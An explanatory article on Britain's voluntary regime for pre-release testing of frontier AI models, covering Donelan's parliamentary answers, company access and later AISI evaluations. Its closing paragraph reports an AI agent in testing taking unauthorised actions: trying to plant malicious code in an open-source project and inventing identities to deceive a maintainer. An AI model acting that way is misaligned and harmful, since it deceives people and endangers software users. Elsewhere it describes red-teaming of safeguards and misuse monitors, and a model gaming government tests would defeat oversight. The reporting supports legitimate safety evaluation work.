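# Michelle Donelan's 2024 defence of voluntary AI model testing in Britain

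## What the companies promised at Bletchley Park

As Britain's Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, a post she held until July 2024, Michelle Donelan defended a voluntary approach to testing advanced artificial intelligence. At an international summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the companies building the most capable systems had promised to let a government body examine those systems before release. They had no legal duty to do so and faced no penalty for refusing. Donelan maintained that testing was under way as agreed and that a law could wait. She had said so in the House of Commons before Politico reported, in April 2024, that most of the leading companies had not given Britain early access. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's summary of that report, only Google DeepMind had.

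The government launched the testing body, the AI Safety Institute (AISI), at the summit as part of Donelan's department, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. AISI was to concentrate on frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. Whether the companies kept their promises to AISI depends on what they promised, and the published record contains less about that than the speeches of the time suggest.

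### Why test before release

Pre-deployment access lets an outside tester examine a model before its release. Post-deployment testing examines a model that the public or customers can already use. AISI tested publicly available models in April 2024, an exercise it announced in its *Fourth progress report*. Such testing needs little help from the developer, but by then anyone who means harm can use the model too. If the developer has published the whole model for download, nobody can recall the downloaded copies.

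Emran Mian, the director general for digital technologies in Donelan's department, explained the government's reasoning to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee six days after the summit (transcript in *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, 2023). He thought it right that companies test their own models, but said that relying on them alone gave officials "some pause for thought". Companies had commercial reasons to rush to market, and there was the old problem of "marking their own homework", a phrase he took from Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister. He added that evaluation was a young science, which strengthened the case for spending public money on it.

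At the same hearing, Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who had been one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit, said that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had tested GPT-4 responsibly. The company finished the model in the summer of 2022 and then spent six months testing it, largely in-house with a few outside contractors. Clifford doubted that this would last, because OpenAI had had no serious rival at the time and now every month of testing delayed a product's release by a month. He also thought that private firms could not test properly for the most serious cyber and biological dangers, because they lack a state's knowledge of the threats.

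### "Early or priority access"

The companies made their first promise in May 2023, five months before the summit, when Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind (Google's AI division, based in London) and Anthropic (the American developer of the Claude models) at Downing Street. According to the UK government's note of the meeting, they agreed to work closely with a new AI taskforce, which later became AISI. On 12 June Sunak (2023), in *PM London Tech Week speech*, announced that the three companies had "committed to give early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes".

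The "or" in that phrase meant a company could keep to the wording by giving priority access to a model already on sale. A week after the speech, it was "still unclear what type of data" the companies would share, according to The Next Web's *UK’s ‘early access’ to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023).

The fullest account of what followed is TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). Downing Street had negotiated the wording with the companies but none of the technical detail, and a small team there was still working out what the deal meant after Sunak had announced it. The government then asked for the models' weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained network. Weights are a company's most valuable secret, and the companies refused outright. Officials realised that they could run most of their planned tests through an ordinary chat interface,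 dropped the request, and privately conceded that it had been a mistake.

That left the worry that a company might watch the government's tests on its own servers and tune the model to pass them. The two sides agreed that the companies would keep no logs of the tests and would not ask individual testers to identify themselves. Clifford confirmed the "logging-free access" to MPs in November. He also told them, in a single answer, that the three companies had already agreed to give access and that the detailed access agreements "are being negotiated", so the terms were still unsettled five months after Sunak's announcement.

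### The text of 2 November 2023

*Safety Testing* (2023), a short UK government document, sets out the Bletchley testing agreement, a non-binding understanding between governments and AI companies on testing new models before and after release. In it Britain, as chair, states what the participants in one session had "recognised", "acknowledged" and planned.

Ten countries (Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United States and Britain) and the European Union made up the government side. China had signed the broader Bletchley Declaration on AI risks the day before but did not take part in this session. Clifford told MPs that the organisers had always meant the session for "like-minded" countries, whose companies operate in one another's markets.

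The statement lists ten industry names: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. Google DeepMind belongs to Google, so these are nine separate companies. Clifford also counted nine, including Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, which he called "X". A news report by the law firm Pinsent Masons, *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit*, gives nine of the ten names and omits xAI.

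In the operative sentence, these companies recognised "the importance of bringing together governments and actors developing AI" to collaborate on testing the next generation of models for "critical national security, safety and societal risks". All the participants acknowledged that the risks of new models should be rigorously assessed before and after deployment. They also expressed an ambition to work together to put the outcomes of the session into practice.

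The statement does not contain the word "access". The only task it assigns to developers alone is to devise and conduct safety testing, which they were already doing. Its only concrete deadline is for Britain's AISI, which was to build its evaluation process in time to assess the next generation of models, including those due for release in 2024.

The governments recognised that they had an increasing role in ensuring external evaluations took place, but only for frontier models "developed within their countries". Most of the companies in the room were American. Read strictly, the clause gives the US government the leading part in testing OpenAI's or Anthropic's models and leaves Britain with Google DeepMind, which is itself part of an American group. The drafters added that this did not affect governments' responsibility to protect their citizens wherever a model is in use, and Britain could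 base a claim on that. Still, an American company that preferred to deal with its own government could have found support in the text.

The gaps are easy to list and each of them mattered later:

- **Which models.** "Next generation" has no definition. A developer could argue that an upgrade to an existing model fell outside it.
- **How long before release.** An afternoon would satisfy the word "before" as well as the six months that OpenAI had spent on GPT-4.
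- **How deep.** Nothing in the statement settles whether testers get a chat window, a version with the safeguards switched off, or the weights. Clifford gave MPs a sensible rule, that governments should be able to test a model in whatever form the public will receive it. A chatbot would then need testing as a chatbot, and an openly published model in full. He reported agreement on that principle, but it is not in the text.
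- **Who tests.** The participants endorsed "external evaluations" without giving AISI a right to carry them out.
- **What follows a refusal.** Nothing does. Nor does any company undertake to delay a release if the tests turn up something alarming.

Clifford told the Commons committee that the agreement was not a law and that in theory the companies "can renege and walk away from it tomorrow". The government believed they had entered into it in good faith.

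### The agreement as ministers described it

Ministers and officials gave a much firmer account. At the close of the summit, Sunak (2023) announced in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* a "landmark agreement" under which governments and companies would "work together on testing the safety of new AI models before they are released". He also welcomed the companies' agreement to deepen the "privileged access" that Britain already had. According to UKTN's *Companies agree to test safety of AI models before release, says Sunak*, it was unclear whether the deal was voluntary or binding.

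The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), the official summary of the whole summit, went further. According to the summary, the participants had agreed to "state-led testing" of the next generation of models before release, and the companies had agreed to support independent evaluation of their next models. Britain also "welcomed commitments" from companies to work with AISI on pre-deployment testing. Donelan's department repeated both points about the companies to Parliament a week later, in the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023).

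Clifford's version was the most specific. He told MPs that the companies would work with governments, "including national security actors", to test their next models for the most extreme risks before release. He described a firmer obligation on companies than the statement does, but a narrower set of dangers, since the statement also covers societal harms. When an MP asked whether the developers had agreed to full access, he said she would see in the statement that they "agree to provide access consistent with pre-deployment testing", but those words do not appear in it.

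Donelan addressed the Commons on 9 November, in the debate recorded in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023). She described "an agreement on Government-led testing pre-deployment of the models" and called it "truly a game changer". She later assured the House that the models due out within the next six months would be tested before deployment, although she could not compel the companies to comply. Matt Rodda, speaking for Labour, which wanted binding rules, asked what would happen if a company decided to stop co-operating, and whether any mechanism existed to prevent it. In reply, Donelan discussed computing power, existing regulators and the timing of legislation, but did not answer either question.

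The companies may have promised more at the summit than the chair wrote down. Clifford had helped to organise it, and it would be odd for a government to tell Parliament about commitments that nobody had made. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong after the Politico report, the user robertm argued that the published plan contained no affirmative commitment to submit future models to AISI. Someone replied that many people in AI policy, including some at AISI, had spoken of such commitments as real. They thought the companies must have known what people believed and had a responsibility to correct it if it was wrong.

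The companies' public statements were cautious, however. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* includes warm statements from seven company executives. Sam Altman of OpenAI looked forward "to working with the Institute", Dario Amodei of Anthropic to "partnering closely", and Nick Clegg of Meta offered help with "effective and workable benchmarks". None of the seven mentioned handing over an unreleased model. On this evidence, a company that later withheld a model from AISI would have gone against what ministers had told Parliament, and probably against the spirit of the session, without breaching any published term.

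### What AISI could and could not do

AISI inherited the taskforce's initial £100 million and a promise of similar yearly funding to the end of the decade. By February 2024 it had about two dozen researchers. Its paper on methods that month (AI Safety Institute, 2024) described sets of test questions, attempts by experts to break a model's safeguards, studies of how much more a model helps a would-be attacker than a web search does, and trials of models acting on their own. AISI could not test every released model, so it chose models by estimated risk, based on factors such as the computing power used in training and how widely a model would be available.

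The AI Safety Institute (AISI) had no authority over the companies. The UK government's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), states that AISI "is not a regulator". Its evaluations were not pass/fail tests, it would not designate any system as safe, and it would take no responsibility for release decisions. AISI described its role as "a secondary check". If its testers found a serious danger in an unreleased model, they could tell the developer and inform ministers, but they could not stop the launch.

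AISI also could not insist on seeing a model. In AISI's founding paper, which has a foreword by Donelan, the government acknowledged that the institute's research and evaluations "will depend on access to frontier AI systems". The companies had made their June pledge to the taskforce, and it did not automatically extend to AISI. The government wrote, "We will seek that these companies will also provide access for the Institute".

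## Donelan's claim that the companies were cooperating

Outsiders could not see which developers had let AISI test an unreleased model, and Parliament relied on Donelan to tell it. MPs and peers questioned her on the subject four times between December 2023 and April 2024. She first described a promise and later described work in progress, but she did not name a company that had given AISI access to an unreleased model on any of the four occasions.

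### December 2023: the promise as proof

Donelan gave evidence to the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 13 December 2023, six weeks after the summit (*Oral evidence*, 2023). Graham Stringer, a Labour MP, told her that academics at Harvard had raised the worry that a few very clever libertarians with little regard for democracy controlled the technology companies, and asked whether she agreed.

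"No, absolutely not", Donelan replied. As proof, she said the companies had "voluntarily signed up" at Bletchley "to allow for pre-deployment testing". They had also published their safety policies when she asked.

The companies had at least made their safety policies public, whereas the Bletchley agreement recorded only what they had said they would do. Its published text did not mention access, and the agreement had not yet been tested in practice.

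Donelan more or less acknowledged this at the same hearing. Rebecca Long Bailey, another Labour MP, asked whether the testing announced at the summit had begun. Donelan said it had, but only on "some of the previous models". AISI had not evaluated the next generation "because they are not ready to be evaluated yet". She expected those models within six months. This was a reasonable answer in December, and it gave MPs a rough date, mid-June 2024, for judging whether the companies had kept their word.

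Greg Clark, the committee's Conservative chair, was wary of companies that seemed so keen to help. "They would say that, wouldn't they?" he remarked. He was concerned that large developers might welcome rules that kept smaller rivals out. In her reply, Donelan listed things that "companies need to do more of", including "access and transparency to enable us to do evaluations", though in the same session she also offered the agreement as proof of the companies' good faith.

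### February and March 2024: testing begins

Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, was AISI's unpaid chair. On 5 February 2024, he announced in his third progress report, *AI Safety Institute*: "We have started pre-deployment testing on models from leading AI companies" (Hogarth, 2024). He presented this as putting the Bletchley agreement into practice, but did not name the models or the companies.

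A day later techUK, the trade body for Britain's technology industry, named two companies. Its *Third Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute* (2024) said that AISI had begun testing systems "for companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind", which had agreed at the summit to government testing. The names do not come from Hogarth's report. Someone at techUK may have heard them from officials or picked two well-known summit participants as examples.

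Donelan appeared before the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee on the same day, 6 February. The transcript, *Corrected oral evidence* (2024), records Baroness Harding, a Conservative peer, asking what progress AISI had made in assessing risks. "The institute is already testing the models," Donelan answered. "That work has begun." She said the government would not provide "a running commentary" on which models AISI was testing and when, because some of that information was "highly commercially sensitive".

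Harding said she was not sure she understood what this meant in terms of progress. Donelan then went through the categories of risk that AISI was studying. A little later, she said testing would improve safety because AISI would identify risks in the models coming forward "so that the developers can fix them", but she gave no example of a developer having fixed one.

She had also promised the peers a fuller update that Friday, 9 February, when the AI Safety Institute (AISI) published its paper on methods. Its case studies were demonstrations for the Bletchley summit, some by AISI and some by outside partners. In one, users broke through a language model's safeguards immediately with basic prompting. In another, AISI's researchers put 101 microbiology questions to a series of language models and found that accuracy had risen from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. AISI said the demonstrations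 were meant to show a broad audience the state of the field and were not robust evaluations research. They could not show which companies had given access since November.

On 21 February Peter Kyle, Labour's science spokesman, who would succeed Donelan that July, asked her in the Commons why Britain had no mandatory reporting for frontier models when, he said, America and the EU already had it. According to Hansard's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2024), Donelan answered this question about a legal duty on companies by pointing to a testing body: "we have the world's first ever institute doing pre-deployment testing".

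Her department went further after the Budget of 6 March, claiming that tests had been completed. Jeremy Hunt, the Chancellor, had confirmed that AISI had carried out "the world's first evaluations by any government" of frontier models before and after release, according to the UK government's *Spring Budget puts UK on fast-track to becoming science and technology superpower* (2024). The department again named no model or developer.

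### Greg Clark's question of 17 April

Clark raised the subject again in the House of Commons on 17 April, in an exchange with Donelan recorded in Hansard's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2024). He reminded her that the leading developers would soon release more sophisticated models. He asked her to confirm that AISI "has had access to those models, as was agreed at Bletchley Park", and to say whether developers had made any changes AISI had requested.

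Donelan replied that AISI was the first institute anywhere to test models both before and after deployment, and that its work was "in line with the agreement" made at Bletchley. She said she could not get into "the specifics of which models we are testing", which was highly commercially sensitive. Where AISI found risks, she said, "we expect relevant action to be taken". She added that developers were responsible for making their models safe and that the government was committed to holding them to account.

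This sounds like a yes. Whether it is one depends on which of four claims a listener takes her to be making.

| Possible claim | What Donelan said about it on 17 April 2024 |
|---|---|
| AISI tests some models before release | She asserted it |
| Every company in the Bletchley agreement has given access | She did not address it, and cited commercial sensitivity |
| AISI tests every major new model before release | She did not address it, and cited commercial sensitivity |
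| Developers change their models when AISI asks | She stated an expectation and gave no instance |

Donelan made the weakest of the four claims. One model from one company would be enough to make it true. Clark had asked about all the models that the leading developers were about to release, and Donelan neither confirmed nor denied anything about the full set.

Nine companies had taken part in the agreement, which concerned their next generation of models. An MP who heard that testing was going ahead "in line with the agreement" could reasonably have concluded that all nine were complying. Donelan did not say that they were, but she also said nothing that would have corrected that impression.

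Her answer about changes to models was similarly incomplete. Clark asked whether developers had made any, and she told him what the government expected of them. There may have been nothing to report yet, since a test that finds no serious problem leads to no request for changes. But she could have said that too without identifying any company.

It is also hard to see what "holding them to account" could have meant, since no law required the companies to do anything. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024) surveyed policy that August and classed the EU's measures as regulation and the British and American ones as "policy initiatives and voluntary commitments". A government that relies on voluntary commitments can still embarrass a company that breaks one, but only if it is willing to name the company.

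### Politico's report

On 19 April, two days after Donelan's answer, Politico published *Rishi Sunak struggles to implement his 'landmark' AI testing deal*. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee summarised the article's findings in paragraph 88 of its May report on AI governance. According to this summary, only Google DeepMind had allowed pre-release testing, of its Gemini model, while Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI "had yet to grant access" to their unreleased models.

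This summary covers four of the nine companies and gives no information about Amazon, Inflection, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI beyond what the word "only" implies. A company that had not yet granted access had not necessarily refused it. It might have had no model ready, or might still have been negotiating terms, as the first three companies to promise access had been the previous November.

Even so, Politico's report is consistent with Donelan's answer. If AISI had tested Gemini before its release, then it was doing pre-deployment testing, as she told the Commons. By Politico's account, what she told the Lords committee on 6 February and Kyle on 21 February was also true, even though three of the world's best-known AI developers had still not let AISI see an unreleased model.

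The argument she made in December is weaker. She had treated signing up as proof that the companies were willing, but if Politico was right, most of the best-known participants had still not allowed the testing she said they had signed up to, five and a half months after the summit. She had also assured the Commons in November that AISI would test the models due within six months before they were deployed, and that period was nearly over.

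### Was the report right?

Some evidence counts against the Politico report. Hogarth had written in February of "models" from "companies", and if he meant both plurals literally, Google DeepMind was not the only company. The techUK article suggests that the second was Anthropic, though it may have used the name only as an example. Someone on an online forum also claimed, second-hand, that insiders thought the Politico report was wrong, but such hearsay should not count for much.

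Hogarth's fourth progress report, of 20 May, is better evidence because he chaired AISI and wrote it a month after the Politico story. In the report, which is on the AI Security Institute's website, he wrote that the leading companies had shown "real engagement" with AISI's testing of models before deployment. He promised to share more in due course but did not mention Politico.

But engagement can range from handing over a model to attending meetings about how to do so. In the same passage, Hogarth described the Budget announcement more exactly than the government had in March. He said "we ran our tests on a frontier model before it was deployed", while the government's press release referred to "frontier AI models before and after release". Both can be accurate if AISI tested one model before its release and others afterwards, which is also what one would expect if Politico was right about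 Gemini.

Hogarth used the singular, but he was describing work done by early March, and AISI may have tested other models between then and 20 May. It may also have begun tests in February that it had not finished by the Budget. Still, this is the only completed pre-release test that he described in either of his 2024 progress reports up to that point. If several companies had given access by May, AISI would have had good reason to say how many, because a second summit was opening in Seoul that week and an embarrassing news story had appeared a month earlier. Most likely, AISI had tested one model before release, or perhaps a few, and was in talks with companies that had not yet given it access.

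That May, AISI published results from its April tests of five publicly available models. The tests covered cyber-attacks, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and the ability to act autonomously. Hogarth reported that even basic "jailbreaks", prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules, could defeat the safeguards. Because these models were already public, the results are not evidence that AISI had access to unreleased ones.

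### What the secrecy protected

Donelan had a serious reason for saying so little. If a minister tells the Commons that AISI is testing a particular unreleased model, competitors learn that the model exists and roughly how close it is to launch. A developer that feared such disclosures would have a good reason to keep AISI out, and AISI could have lost the access it already had.

The AI Safety Institute kept the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could use them to manipulate the results. It planned to publish only a selection of its findings, leaving out proprietary, sensitive and national security information.

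There is a case for refusing to answer even harmless questions. If Donelan had said yes whenever a company had given access and cited confidentiality whenever it had not, MPs would soon have worked out that citing confidentiality meant no access. A minister who wants to protect any of this information therefore has to give the same non-answer every time.

None of this quite covers Clark's question, since he did not ask for the name of a model. Donelan could have told him how many of the nine companies had given access, or whether any had declined, and competitors would have learned little from the number alone. She could also have offered to tell the committee in private. In December she had invited its members to a private showing of AISI's demonstrations, so she did not object in principle to showing MPs things that the public could not see.

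Commercial sensitivity also fades once a model is on sale. Its existence is then public, and disclosing that AISI tested it beforehand reveals little beyond the developer's cooperation, which most developers would be glad to advertise. Hogarth's May report did not name the model, even though its developer had already deployed it.

The secrecy left Parliament with no independent way of checking Donelan's answer of 17 April, which would have been the same whether one company or all nine had opened their models. In the UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a written answer of 9 May, Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, said that AISI reported directly to the Secretary of State, who would update Parliament "in the usual way". AISI would publish its findings where appropriate, subject to the same limits on proprietary, sensitive and security information. Donelan, who had told MPs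 that the companies were cooperating, therefore also controlled most of the evidence that could have shown whether they were.

The government's refusal to say who had given access also protected the companies. Under a voluntary approach, a developer that breaks its word risks little except its reputation. If the public cannot tell which developers have handed over their models, a developer that withholds them does not suffer even that damage. Google DeepMind got no official credit for giving access first.

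In January 2026 a member of Parliament noted that Google DeepMind had given AISI early access to Gemini 3, and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. Kanishka Narayan, a minister in the Labour government, replied in the UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the government does not give "a running commentary" on models under test. Donelan had used the same words to the Lords committee almost two years earlier.

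### The demand for names

Neither Donelan nor her department seems to have publicly rebutted the Politico report. She had the chance in May, when she was promoting AISI's work ahead of the Seoul summit. In the UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform*, she praised AISI's decision to give away Inspect, its software for testing models, as part of "the constant drumbeat of UK leadership on AI safety". On 20 May she welcomed AISI's plan for an office in San Francisco as "British leadership in AI in action". According to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*, the office was partly meant to help AISI make more progress with companies based there, such as Anthropic and OpenAI. Politico had reported that both had yet to grant access.

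The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published its report on 28 May, with a general election approaching, and addressed its recommendations to the next government. It praised AISI's staff and how quickly they had built the organisation. It also noted that when Clark questioned Donelan in April, she had not confirmed which models AISI would test before release, and that nobody had confirmed it since.

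They called Politico's findings "suggestions" and qualified them with "if true". They wrote that if AISI could not access unreleased models, this would undermine its mission and its ability to increase public trust in the technology. Testing models already available was worthwhile, but no substitute for the independent assessment that the companies had promised.

The committee then asked for nearly everything that Donelan had withheld. It asked the government to confirm which models AISI had tested before deployment, what kind of tests it had run and, in summary, what it had found. It also asked whether developers had changed their models as a result, and whether any had declined to make changes that AISI requested. Clark had put this question to Donelan on 17 April, but the committee now asked what developers had actually done, so an expectation would not answer it.

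The committee also wanted a list of the models that AISI had been unable to access, with the reasons. It believed that refusing access would contravene the agreement reported from Bletchley, although the published text did not explicitly require developers to grant it. The committee concluded that if any developers had refused, the government "should name them and detail their justification for doing so".

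## What later testing showed about access

Donelan would not name a company on 17 April 2024, but when Anthropic launched Claude 3.5 Sonnet that June, it disclosed that it had first given the model to AISI for a safety evaluation. Hersey (2024), in *Anthropic shared latest AI model with UK AI safety institute*, called this "a rare move" and understood that AISI had so far received models only from Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

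Donelan was still in office at the time. Hersey's count does not establish whether Politico had been right about Anthropic in April, because the company may have begun sharing models after that report or as early as February, as techUK had suggested. The count is stronger evidence about Meta and OpenAI. Meta released Llama 3 on 18 April, the day after Donelan's answer to Clark, and OpenAI released GPT-4o in May. If Hersey's information was correct, neither company had given AISI its model. It is debatable whether these were "next generation" models in the Bletchley sense, but two summit participants had made major releases in the period when Donelan had told MPs to expect tests.

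### Two joint tests in 2024

Anthropic gave a few details in its model card, which describes the model and its safety tests. AISI had tested "a near-final model" and shared its results with its new American counterpart, the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI). *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that the access had probably been as shallow as possible, because Anthropic would have mentioned anything deeper. Google DeepMind, by contrast, had let outside testers turn its safety filters down or off. The post's inference is weak because it relies on what Anthropic didn't say. But the underlying concern is sound, because testers with little time and an ordinary version of a model may miss a dangerous ability that users find later.

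The testing of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet is better documented. The US and UK institutes tested the model jointly before its release on 22 October 2024, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, and US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describe the work in detail in their technical report. But the institutes ran "separate but complementary tests", according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024). They covered biology, cyber-attacks, software development and the model's safeguards, though they shared only the American results on biology.

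*Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, by the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, describes the results as alarming for two reasons. The model did well at biological research tasks once the testers gave it bioinformatics software, and its safeguards had significant shortcomings. The institutes published their findings on 19 November, four weeks after the model became available to the public.

UK AISI lists a second joint pre-release test with its American counterpart, of OpenAI's o1. If Politico was right about Gemini, three of the best-known developers had let AISI test an unreleased model by the end of 2024. An MP might have taken Donelan's April answer to mean that the leading companies were opening their models to testing, and that reading was much closer to the truth in December than in April.

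### The government's reply of January 2025

In a May 2024 report, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee demanded the names of any developers that refused access. It published the Labour government's response on 10 January 2025.

The government said that AISI was working with multiple developers but that many of the details were commercially sensitive and could not be published, according to Whittaker's *Governance of AI*, a summary for the law firm Burges Salmon. Neither this summary nor *Governance of AI* by Wiggin, another law firm, reports any list of models that AISI had been unable to see, the name of a company that had refused, any reason for a refusal, or whether a developer had declined to make a change that AISI wanted. The joint tests had already made part of the answer public, namely that AISI had tested o1. The committee's harder questions were about the models AISI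 had not seen, and a change of governing party made no visible difference to how the government answered them.

Wiggin reports that in January 2025, fourteen months after Bletchley, work was continuing on "securing access agreements with frontier AI developers" for testing before and after release. Developers can give access before an agreement is signed, and some of this work may have been the renewal of older arrangements. Still, the government is unlikely to have had a full set of agreements in April 2024.

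### Google DeepMind and Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google DeepMind was the only company that Politico had credited with early access. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025. On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians accused it of violating its safety commitments from the May 2024 Seoul summit, in an open letter published by the campaign group PauseAI. Nolan (2025) describes the letter in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*.

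Part of the complaint was about the model's safety documentation. Google published the model card 22 days after the release, with only a brief section on safety tests. On 28 April it added a fuller document, which mentioned outside testers without naming them. Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that AISI was among those who had checked the model. But by its own account, it gave AISI the model only after releasing it.

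Google had a fair defence for the late report, because a promise to report publicly on a model's capabilities sets no deadline. Its defence on testing was weaker, because ministers had told Parliament in 2023 that the companies agreed to testing before release. Google had the longest record of access of those companies, yet it launched a leading model without that testing.

The government had already been asked about the Seoul promises in July. Feryal Clark, then a junior minister, said it expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements" and that AISI was in discussions with the major developers, according to the UK Parliament record. Donelan had given Greg Clark much the same answer.

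Later that year Google DeepMind gave AISI early access to Gemini 3. These cases show that calling a company "cooperative" means little, because a developer can share one model early, hold back its successor until after the launch, and share the next one early again.

### What deep access made possible

The strongest evidence for the voluntary approach comes from 2025, when OpenAI gave AISI unusually deep access to GPT-5 and to ChatGPT Agent, a system that carries out tasks online for its user. According to Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, AISI's testers worked with "helpful-only" variants, which do not refuse dangerous requests, and could read the reasoning of the monitoring system meant to catch misuse. They attacked the safeguards repeatedly as OpenAI revised them, and found more than a dozen vulnerabilities. In response, OpenAI changed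 the product, how it enforced its policies and how it trained its filters.

The best-known repair from this period followed testing by the US institute, by then renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could let an attacker take control of a user's session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The US and British institutes both attacked successive versions of the filters protecting Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and Anthropic changed the filters' design as a result.

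These were documented cases of the kind Greg Clark had asked Donelan about, in which developers changed their models after AISI's tests. A reasonable argument for her policy is that this kind of trust takes time to build, and that a minister who had publicly shamed OpenAI in the spring of 2024 might never have got it. But the access OpenAI gave in 2025 is no evidence that it was giving any when she spoke in April 2024, so it doesn't make her description of the position at that time any more complete.

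AISI's standing with the developers was probably at its highest in April 2026. On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it kept from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit flaws in the world's computer networks. AISI was the only government body outside America to receive it for safety testing, and released its findings six days after the announcement, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports continued improvement on capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text, and significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. One of AISI's simulations is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that takes a skilled human about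 20 hours.

AISI's researchers still did not receive information about how developers had trained their top models, The Star reported, and the institute kept much of its research private.

### "Over 30 models"

Ministers began to say how many models AISI had tested. On 28 October 2025 Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told MPs that it had tested "over 30 models from leading AI companies" since November 2023, according to the UK Parliament record. He said that AISI tested models both before and after deployment, but did not say how many it had tested at each stage. He gave the same figure in another parliamentary answer on 28 April 2026, this time naming OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the companies. AISI had tested Mythos Preview between the two answers, so the figure was probably out of date.

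A total like the one in the minister's answer cannot show what share of new models AISI tested before release. To use invented figures, a total of 30 tested models could mean that AISI tested ten of 60 new models before release, or one in six, but it could also mean that AISI tested 30 of 40, or three in four. To tell these cases apart, MPs would need the number of pre-release tests, the number of releases and a definition of a separate model, since developers often issue several versions of one system.

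The total may also include models that AISI could test without anyone's cooperation, such as the five public models of April 2024. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, by then Science Secretary, instructed AISI to test models "wherever they come from, open or closed", as he told the chair of the Commons committee (Kyle, 2025). UK AISI has since measured the hacking abilities of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, Chinese models that anyone can download, and found them only four to seven months behind the leading closed models. This testing is useful, but it doesn't show whether a company kept a promise made at Bletchley.

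Narayan made two broader claims in 2026. In February he told MPs and peers that AISI was "unparalleled globally in its access to models pre-deployment", according to the transcript in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). This compares AISI with other countries' institutes, so it could be true even if AISI saw only a minority of releases. On 20 May he told the Commons that AISI was one of the only labs in the world that had "engaged with all the frontier companies" before they deployed models, as Westminster Brief records. This claim covers more companies than any Donelan had made, but "engaged" is as vague as "engagement" was in Hogarth's report of May 2024.

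Named cases are a better guide than the total, even though they are certainly incomplete. This is the position up to August 2026:

| Company | Known tests before release | Known or reported gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and its upgrade; safeguards of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1; Mythos Preview | Unreleased models not yet shared by April 2024, according to Politico |
| OpenAI | o1; safeguards of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent | No models shared by June 2024, on Hersey's account |
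| Google DeepMind | Gemini in 2024, according to Politico; Gemini 3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, shared only after release |
| Meta | No known case | No models shared by June 2024, on Hersey's account |
| xAI | No known case | No models shared by June 2024, on Hersey's account |

The blanks for Meta and xAI do not prove that either company refused access, since Narayan would not discuss their access in January 2026. In the May exchange, Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP, pointed out that AISI's pre-release work had not stopped xAI's chatbot, Grok, from producing more than three million sexualised images. Narayan answered that a number of those images were already illegal. Neither said that AISI had tested Grok.

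xAI was willing to deal with a government, at least its own. In May 2026 it was one of three companies, with Google and Microsoft, to reach testing agreements with the US government, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had updated the agreements they already had in Washington.

### Washington steps in

Until the summer of 2026, Britain's access to a model depended mainly on whether the company wanted to share it. The US government then began deciding who could have the most capable American models. In June it temporarily barred foreign users from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It later replaced Anthropic and OpenAI in choosing partners for their restricted models, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, which relayed a CNBC report based on two unnamed sources. The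 White House called participation voluntary.

*Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) noted that AISI was at first an exception, testing Mythos 5 while the model was restricted to selected American organisations. For these tests, AISI switched on internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. Its researchers recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In one, an agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it. A human rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm.

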